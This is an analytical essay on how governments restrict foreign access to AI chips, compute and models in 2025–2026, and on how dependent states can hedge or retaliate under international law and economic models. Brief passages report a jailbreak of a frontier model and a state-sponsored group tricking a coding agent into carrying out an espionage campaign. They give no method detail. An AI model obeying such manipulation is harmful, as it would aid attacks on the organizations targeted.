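# Retaliation and Reciprocity When Nations Restrict Access to Each Other's AI

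## What it means to cut a country off from AI

An AI access restriction is a government measure that bars foreigners from using AI models or the computing power behind them, or requires them to get a license first. Such measures matter because firms in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, and banks, hospitals and ministries elsewhere mostly use them over the internet. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call these two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. They see access as a privilege that a producer state grants and can withdraw within days, even from allies.

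How a dependent state can respond depends first on what it has lost. Specialized chips do the arithmetic behind AI. Data centers house the chips, and their operators often rent them out by the hour. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training on those chips. Most users never see that file, since they send requests to a copy that the developer runs. A government can restrict access at each of these layers, with very different effects.

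### Where access can stop

Export controls on chips work slowly because they stop only new deliveries. The United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips for China in stages since October 2022, but chips already in the country keep running, so the loss builds up over a year or more as everyone else installs newer hardware. Smuggling also weakens the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI gives a median estimate of smuggling through 2025 equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

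A government can formally lift a chip control overnight. Washington came close to doing so in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing scheme that the outgoing administration had issued in January. But the buying country still has to order, wait for and install the hardware, and it may have spent the intervening years building its own chip industry, which will remain after the control is lifted. China's is still small. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

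A firm can get around a chip control by renting time on chips in another country. In November 2026, BIS (2026), the US agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to close that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone shipping advanced US chips now needs a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

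The law sets those 90 days. Technically, an operator can end a rental in minutes by closing the account, and can reopen it just as quickly if nobody else has taken the machines. The customer loses the compute, and may also lose its work if it did not keep copies of its data and models elsewhere.

A hosted model, which users reach over the internet while its maker keeps the files, is the easiest kind to cut off. The developer blocks some accounts or turns the model off, and every application that depends on it fails immediately. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers worldwide after a US licensing order, because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Turning a model back on is just as easy, so this kind of cut-off is technically the most reversible. Users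 may not return so easily, because a ministry that has lost a service without notice has good reason to keep a second supplier from then on.

Weights are different again, because a copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. A government can ban a developer from sending weights abroad, with immediate effect on the next model, and can lift the ban at any time, but it cannot control copies that have already left. Governments have not settled whether weights are the right layer to control. The United States created a control on some weights in January 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026. China moved the other way in October 2026. Its proposed export controls would cover the overseas deployment of restricted models but not online access to them, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

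For dependent states, the most important case is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi downloads one. The hospital can then run the model on its own computers without contacting the developer, who has no account to close or key to revoke. The developer can delete the file from its website, but other people hold copies and can post them again. A producer state could declare the hospital's use illegal, but it would then have to find a way to enforce that in Kenya. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines open weights as distinct from remote access because others can run and adapt the model without continuing to depend on a central provider.

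The hospital still needs hardware, and it has no right to the next version. Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot AI presented as an open model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Gomes points out that countries without such machines can run smaller models on ordinary servers, which helps but leaves them well short of the frontier. Open weights therefore protect a country from a sudden cut-off, but not from a slow one through restrictions on chips.

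### Who holds the compute, and what they still import

Most countries would struggle to run a frontier model on their own soil. Gomes cites a 2024 survey in which only 39 countries hosted a public cloud region (a cluster of data centers that a cloud company opens to customers), and only 30 of those offered the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI runs on.

Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined share of the United States and China at about 90 percent of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems. That matches Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025, which gives the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent. The estimate covers only the large AI clusters in the dataset that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes, so it leaves out a good deal of smaller capacity. A newer Epoch AI estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records to track chips, including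 those that China makes. By that count, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Ninety percent is therefore a fair figure for large clusters, but the combined share of AI chips in general is a little over 80 percent. The United States has five to seven times as much computing power as China, depending on the measure.

These shares are based on where the chips are located. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

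Neither producer state can make all this hardware alone. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design, and a handful of them have very few suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It uses lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from ASML in the Netherlands. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and its three main suppliers, two of them South Korean, have effectively sold out. Big customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Chipmakers also use helium, and Calcalist reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran conflict disrupted helium supplies.

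The United States relies on China for rare earths and other minerals, while China relies on foreign memory and chipmaking equipment. China looks more vulnerable. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It also estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute, under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Some states that depend on others for models, especially the Netherlands and South Korea, therefore control supplies that the producer states need.

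### Who controls a data center

Dependent states may also have leverage over the producers through foreign-owned data centers on their territory. The strength of that leverage depends on who can give orders to whom.

The host state is the country where the data center stands. The owner holds title to the building or the machines, which may belong to different firms. The operator runs the facility or sells cloud services from it. The home state of an owner or operator is the country where that company is based. The customer rents capacity and runs its own software on it. AI developers are very often customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

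Suppose a Malaysian fund owns a data center near Johor Bahru, an American cloud company runs it, and a Japanese carmaker trains models there. Malaysia has a claim to regulate the data center under the territorial principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its soil. The United States has a claim under the nationality principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, wherever they act. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call the operator a "jurisdictional hook" for its home state. This hook gives the United States wide reach, since US companies operate about half of the data centers outside the country by investment value. Japan may also claim authority over its users' data. US export law applies to the chips as well, and the November 2026 rule covers later transfers and changes of use abroad,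 even by someone who had no part in the original sale.

A state can have a claim without having control. Malaysia can send in the police, cut the power or withdraw an operating permit. The United States can order the cloud company to lock every account from its American offices and fine it if it refuses. Richardson and colleagues think the outcome depends on each state's power to enforce, the company's cooperation and the agreements between the states. Liu and Turobov make a similar point about the whole supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in it and Swiss territory hosts one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnamese territory hosts four, but neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

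### Retaliation, reciprocity and hedging

A state that has lost access, or expects to, may respond in ways that look similar from outside. It retaliates when it penalizes another state for something that state did. In 2010, after a Chinese and a Japanese vessel collided near the disputed Senkaku Islands, China temporarily stopped exporting rare earths to Japan. Japan needed them, though they had nothing to do with the collision. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, uses the case as its opening example of Chinese pressure through supply chains.

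Reciprocity leaves a state less choice of means than retaliation does, because it involves treating another state as that state treats it. This can mean matching the other state's openness as well as its restrictions. A possible case came in July 2026, weeks after the US order on Anthropic's models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign use of its own best models. The reported reasons were national security and control of the technology, so it is hard to tell how much of this was a response to Washington and how much China might have done anyway.

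Hedging means reducing dependence on a supplier without retaliating against it. Most governments seem to be doing this already. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 16 governments backing sovereign AI projects (models or data centers meant to give a country its own capability) in 2023, and 67 plus the European Union by mid-2026. A February 2026 CNAS article attributed much of the appeal to unease about US policy, including the worry that Washington would restrict access or use dependence as leverage. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes hedging as using AI from several countries at once.

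A hedge can still reduce the supplier's sales, so the effects alone don't always distinguish it from retaliation. One rough test is whether the state would do the same thing if the supplier never noticed. If it would, it is probably hedging, because retaliation requires the other side to feel the harm and know where it came from.

### What international law allows

Lawyers classify these responses differently, by whether the responding state breaks a legal obligation. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks none, such as expelling diplomats, ending aid, or refusing to sell something that no treaty requires the state to sell. A state may do this for any reason. A countermeasure is an act that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty duty, but that the law excuses because it responds to an earlier unlawful act by the other state.

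The Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts set out the conditions for countermeasures. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted them in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law that binds every state. The injured state may act only against the state that wronged it, and only to bring that state back into compliance, not to punish it. It must first call on the other state to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it urgently needs to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, should be reversible as far as possible, and must end when the other state complies. It may never involve force or violate fundamental human rights. A state decides for itself whether it has grounds for countermeasures, and it is liable if it is mistaken.

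Proportionality limits how far a country may retaliate. Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube in breach of a 1977 treaty, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own side. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had acted unlawfully, but that the diversion was a disproportionate response because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

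A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken international law, and many AI cut-offs are probably lawful. The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that a state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty requires it to continue. Trade treaties do restrict export bans, and some cover online services, but they also contain security exceptions that governments invoke freely. A state that has been lawfully cut off can still withhold its own models, or its minerals where no treaty prevents it, because withholding them is also retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. Seizing an American company's data center without compensation would normally breach the protection that customary law and investment treaties give to foreign property, and the host state could excuse it as a countermeasure only by showing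 that the United States had broken the law first.

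## The access restrictions of 2025 and 2026

The main US restrictions of this period rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a license before goods, software or technology leave the country. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the department wrote and abandoned worldwide controls on chips and model weights, cut off foreigners' access to two hosted models for 18 days, and then moved to restrict rented compute. Allied governments objected and companies looked for other suppliers, but no US ally appears to have retaliated.

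### The Diffusion framework of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights), anywhere in the world. It relaxed these requirements by varying amounts for three groups of countries.

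| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Companies based there could generally buy without a license if they certified compliance | No license needed if the recipient met security conditions |
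| Most other countries | Commerce would normally approve licenses up to a national cap through 2027 | Commerce would normally refuse |
| China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Commerce would normally refuse | Commerce would normally refuse |

The national cap was about 50,000 H100s, or 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. Small buyers could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and a government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap doubled. A company that passed a security review got its own allowance in each country, rising from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The agency set these allowances so that clusters built under them would stay roughly a year behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

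The rule set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because weaker models were already available around the world, so controlling them would achieve little. It exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less capable than the best open one. It also did not restrict hosted use. A bank in Mumbai could have kept sending requests to any American model, and an American company could have stored its model's weights in an Indian data center under security conditions. An Indian company that wanted to hold the weights itself would probably have been refused.

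Ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, which split the single market. The European Commission objected at once, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Chip companies objected too. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration dropped the scheme. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status". The official reasons therefore included the foreign complaint, but the new administration also had its own grounds for discarding its predecessor's AI policy, and it is hard to tell how much the protests added.

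The United States kept its controls on chips for China but eased some of them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Beijing then discouraged its own labs from buying the H200, to push demand toward Chinese chips. On May 31 the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a license for advanced chips wherever it operates. That requirement dated from 2023 and covered buying chips but not renting time on someone else's, which remained open until November.

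### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most capable models, and barred access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Under the order, Anthropic needed a license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

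Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that a license requirement applies to it, without public notice or a comment period. Exporters ordinarily learn whether they need a license from published regulations. Anthropic had to comply the same evening, whereas exporters had four months to prepare for the Diffusion rule.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* names two legal bases for the letter: the 2018 act's section on interim controls over emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which deals with the risk that an item will reach foreign military-intelligence users.

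The order was about foreigners, but Americans lost access too because of the "deemed export" doctrine. Under this doctrine, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in Chicago counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality, but many requests reach a model through other companies' software, from people the developer never deals with. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

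The order also applied to the labs' own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a figure of up to 70 percent foreign-born among technical staff at leading US labs, and conclude that such a ban locks most of the engineers out of their own models. That probably overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens, and US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. The Diffusion rule had avoided this problem by exempting the foreign staff of American and partner-country companies from its controls on model weights.

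Lawyers disagreed about whether using a hosted model is an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asked whether a provider has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply while the weights stay in place. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the regulations cover releasing a file or sending a dataset but fit awkwardly with a service open to anyone at any time. Only 17 months before the June order, the same agency had presented continued access to hosted models as an advantage of its approach. By restricting that access, the order went further than the Diffusion rule, and on its face it treated a British hospital no better than a Chinese one.

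The department lifted the order in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a license for either model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff. International access returned on July 1. But Graylin and Rosenwasser reported that same day that the government had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

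### The disputed reasons

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg published the text on June 16. The department's reasons for sending it are much less certain. Anthropic said that the letter cited national security without giving details of the concern, and most accounts of the motive come from people with a stake in the matter.

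Anthropic said the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. It described the method as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Hoefer writes that another company reported jailbreaking Mythos in a way that alarmed officials, and that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research.

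He also mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and that officials feared an adversary could copy its abilities. This would fit the letter's military-intelligence provision well. But the report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

The government had reasons to worry even if this jailbreak was minor. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations, in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and that this kind of ability reportedly prompted the order.

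The risk to other countries depends heavily on which test Washington was applying. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defense relied on the first test. If the government adopts that test, cut-offs should be rare. If it looks only at the ability, almost any frontier model could qualify. The second test would also be easier to administer, because officials would not need to know what every rival model can do. Hoefer takes the case for it seriously, since nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. The department has published no standard that would let a foreign government guess which models are at risk.

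### How allies and suppliers reacted

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. The European Commission demanded in response that such measures not discriminate against partners. G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the week after the order, so they had an early chance to raise the matter with President Trump in person. The EU also pursued it in talks with the US government.

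These responses were all diplomatic. The Commission asked for equal treatment, which is a claim to reciprocity, but attached no penalty to a refusal. No allied government is known to have retaliated or publicly threatened to. Eighteen days is a short time to prepare a trade measure, and the first exemptions had arrived by the second week. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what allies would do in a six-month cut-off.

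Suppliers moved faster. On June 13 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it marketed as offering access without borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the order. That seems right for the marketing, but Z.ai and Rio must have begun work on their models long before June 12.

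The same caution applies to the wider shift they describe. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth had presumably happened before the order, and low prices can explain much of it. The order changed the argument for switching. Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, published a post urging customers worldwide to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

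### The rule of November 2026 on remote access

The November rule came out of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

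President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, fear of China's response had already delayed a US restriction, but the only evidence is this remark, which Trump made while explaining a quarrel in his cabinet. In announcing the rule, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said they had never seen such a thing.

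The legal text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the agency released on November 15, filed for public inspection on November 16 and put into force on November 19. Its central provision requires a license for chips going to data centers with large customers from China and the other listed countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP, the agency's own unit, or about 760 H100s. The rule applies according to where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The department will decide applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, which covers a large commercial use of Chinese companies' rented chips.

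Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unit. Operators therefore cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading a customer over several buildings. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta, each site is well below the limit, but if the operator runs them as one system, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies.

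Tang reports that overseas data centers serving companies from the listed countries must identify their end users. Chip exporters and foreign foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in those countries. In practice, the United States is asking companies in other countries to collect information for it about their clients. If local privacy law or contracts prevent this, an operator has to choose between those obligations and the US rules.

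The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The agency cites a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian company with an identical data center has to apply. The five governments may see this as favoring American business as much as protecting American security. The exemption also gives investors a reason to put more of the region's compute under American ownership, which would extend Washington's reach in these countries and leave more American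 property within reach of their governments.

The rule formally removed most of the Diffusion framework, including its control on weights, and restored older license requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states. It kept the framework's extension of the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, to advanced chips sent to any destination. Advanced chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore remain within US jurisdiction wherever they go.

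Most unusually, the agency warned host governments as well as companies. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider consequences including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Companies involved could end up on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license for American goods. A state that shelters Chinese customers in its data centers therefore risks losing trade unrelated to AI.

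The Southeast Asian governments had been moving toward Washington's position before the text appeared. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed for possible false declarations about servers bound for Malaysia. On November 13 Malaysia's trade ministry said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. Malaysia was also considering a law to supervise data centers and the use of high-performance chips, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, warned that the US measures would depress demand for AI compute in the region's existing and planned data centers, and that Malaysia could suffer most. These responses include complaints and promises of cooperation, but no threats against the United States. Beijing is a different case, although it proposed controls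 on its own models in October, too early to be a response to this rule.

The text may still change, as the agency is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be among the main disputed points. The firm also says some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are contestable, which matters to operators who believed those contracts were lawful when they signed them.

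## When a state gains by retaliating

No ally seems to have penalized the United States for the June order, and the Southeast Asian governments covered by the November rule responded with complaints and offers of help. Whether this restraint was weakness or good judgment depends on what a penalty could have won these governments and how much it would have hurt them. Economists and political scientists have tools for estimating both, although they built most of them for trade and finance.

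### Control of a hub

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why a few states can hurt many others at once. Companies tend to route their business through whichever intermediary most others already use, so a handful of hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny others access to it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

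A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, barred it from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and ending that ban became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks. The United States had many internet hubs, and its intelligence agencies collected huge amounts of data from them. But it had no convenient law for making American internet companies cut off other countries, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests.

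Hosted AI models now meet both conditions, as the June order showed. Surveillance is also technically possible, because a developer that runs a model for a foreign ministry receives the ministry's prompts. Cutting off the ministry's access would end the supply of prompts, so a producer state has a selfish reason to keep the service open.

Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market with no hub, because it has enough sellers that no state controls a single point of access. Open-weight models bring AI closer to this kind of market because anyone can copy them. Advanced chips are far from it because nearly all of them come from one Taiwanese company.

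### Measuring dependence

What a buyer loses in a cut-off depends on how much it was buying from that supplier and how easily it can find a replacement. A standard formula combines the two. Let w be the supplier's share of the buyer's spending, and let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch. With s = 3, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price cuts relative purchases from it by about 3 percent. If the supplier disappears, the buyer's price index (the cost of getting the same overall benefit) goes up by a factor of

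(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

The formula comes from a common model of demand in which each supplier contributes a term to a sum, and the price index equals that sum raised to the power −1/(s − 1). Each supplier's share of spending equals its fraction of the sum, so removing a supplier with share w leaves 1 − w of the sum and raises the price index.

If a country buys 80 percent of its AI services from American companies and s is 3, losing those services multiplies the price index by 2.24, so the same benefit costs more than twice as much. If the American share is 50 percent, the factor is 1.41. These numbers and all the worked examples in the rest of this section are illustrative. The table gives the factor for other shares and elasticities.

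| Share of spending lost | s = 1.78 | s = 3 | s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 46.6 | 4.47 | 1.82 |
| 80 percent | 7.87 | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| 50 percent | 2.43 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 20 percent | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

With s = 3, reducing dependence from 80 to 50 percent cuts the extra cost of a cut-off from 124 to 41 percent, so moving less than a third of the country's spending removes two-thirds of the extra cost. Going from 50 to 20 percent removes only another 29 points. The early moves reduce the cost most because it depends on the share of supply that remains after a cut-off. Going from 95 to 85 percent dependence triples that share, from 5 to 15 percent.

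Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, build their measure of a state's economic power on this formula. They set s at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace. Their shorter article *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) argues that an alternative supplier with even 10 percent of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after the West sanctioned it in 2014. They think this helps explain why the much larger sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Russia also had oil and gas to sell, so payment systems can be only part of the explanation.

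For AI, w should measure the share of supply under one government's control. A bank that divides its work among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is protected against one company's failure, but its w for the United States is still 100 percent.

The right value of s is much less certain, and it probably varies by task. Many models can summarize a contract, but fewer appear able to break into software. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026. The open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Still, a country that relies on American models to find security flaws in its power grid should assume a lower s than one that uses them for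 translation.

The formula also doesn't apply to the first few weeks, because Clayton and colleagues let buyers reorganize completely around the remaining suppliers, which takes time. A hospital whose software stops on Friday evening has an s close to zero on Saturday. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates countries' vulnerability with a fixed-price model, which may suit this early period better.

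A rise in the price of AI also raises a country's total costs by a much smaller proportion. If AI makes up 2 percent of a firm's spending and that share stays constant, multiplying the price of AI by 2.24 raises the firm's total costs by about 1.6 percent. This small figure may understate the harm from a cut-off. Clayton and colleagues find that finance is a major source of American power even though most countries spend little on it, because the United States and its allies control so much of the supply and substitutes are poor.

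### Hedging before a cut-off

In their model of coercion, governments move first and set policies for their own firms. A dominant state, the "hegemon," then threatens to cut those firms off from its supplies unless they pay or make concessions. A firm complies as long as complying costs less than losing access. The most the hegemon can extract is therefore the gap between what the firm earns with the hegemon's supplies and what it would earn without them. A government can narrow that gap in advance by subsidizing a home alternative and discouraging use of the foreign service.

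Each government that defends itself this way makes the shared system less useful to everyone else. In the simplest version of the model, every country abandons the hegemon's system entirely, and every country ends up worse off than if none had coerced others or defended against coercion. The hegemon can avoid this and keep its customers by credibly limiting its own demands, for example by accepting the rules of an international organization. By this logic, Washington hurts itself by not publishing a standard for cutting off models, since buyers who cannot tell which models are at risk have reason to hedge against losing any of them.

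Farrell and Newman, following Drezner, think the United States is most likely to lose its position by losing its allies, because European states control important hubs or could build their own. Vladimir Putin made a related point about financial sanctions in 2014, when he said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". An article in Just Security proposes that like-minded states guarantee one another access to AI, on the model of the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed after the 1973 oil crisis to hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies fail. For AI, the closest equivalent to an oil reserve would be spare chips kept in the country, with open-weight models already downloaded.

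All of this concerns hedging rather than retaliation, because only the hegemon can make threats in the model. *The Great Game* (2026), by the same three economists, adds a second hegemon and uses American chips and Chinese AI as its example. Selling chips to China earns money for American firms, but it also improves the Chinese products that other countries could turn to if Washington cut them off. Each hegemon has more reason to hold the other back when their products are closer substitutes, and is content to trade when the products serve different purposes.

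Dependent states that buy from both sides can gain from the rivalry, because the two hegemons' demands partly cancel out. But if Chinese open-weight models become good substitutes for American ones, Washington has a stronger motive to restrict chips, so countries like Brazil or Malaysia may have a better alternative to American models but face tighter controls on the hardware needed to run it. Clayton and colleagues assume that neither hegemon can make its terms depend on the other's, which keeps the mathematics manageable but rules out the two retaliating against each other.

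### The choice after a single cut-off

Suppose a state has lost access and expects never to face the same situation again. It gains by retaliating if

p × V > C

A state can expect to gain by retaliating when pV > C, where V is the value of regaining access, p is how much retaliation raises the chance of regaining it, and C is what the penalty costs the state that imposes it, including the cost of any response it provokes. If V is $4 billion and C is $0.6 billion, retaliation must raise the chance of regaining access by more than 15 percentage points.

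Retaliation has to raise the chance of regaining access. Washington soon lifted the June order anyway, so an ally that had imposed a penalty would have hurt itself to regain access it was about to get back. V also depends on the layer, since access to a hosted model can be restored faster than a supply of chips. Sometimes the restricted state no longer wants what it lost, as when Beijing steered its labs away from the H200.

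Hedging also lowers V, so a government that has prepared well has less reason to retaliate. If the country in the example had first cut its dependence from 80 to 50 percent, its extra cost would fall by two-thirds. If V fell in proportion, to about $1.3 billion, retaliation would have to raise the chance of reversal by 45 percentage points to be worthwhile.

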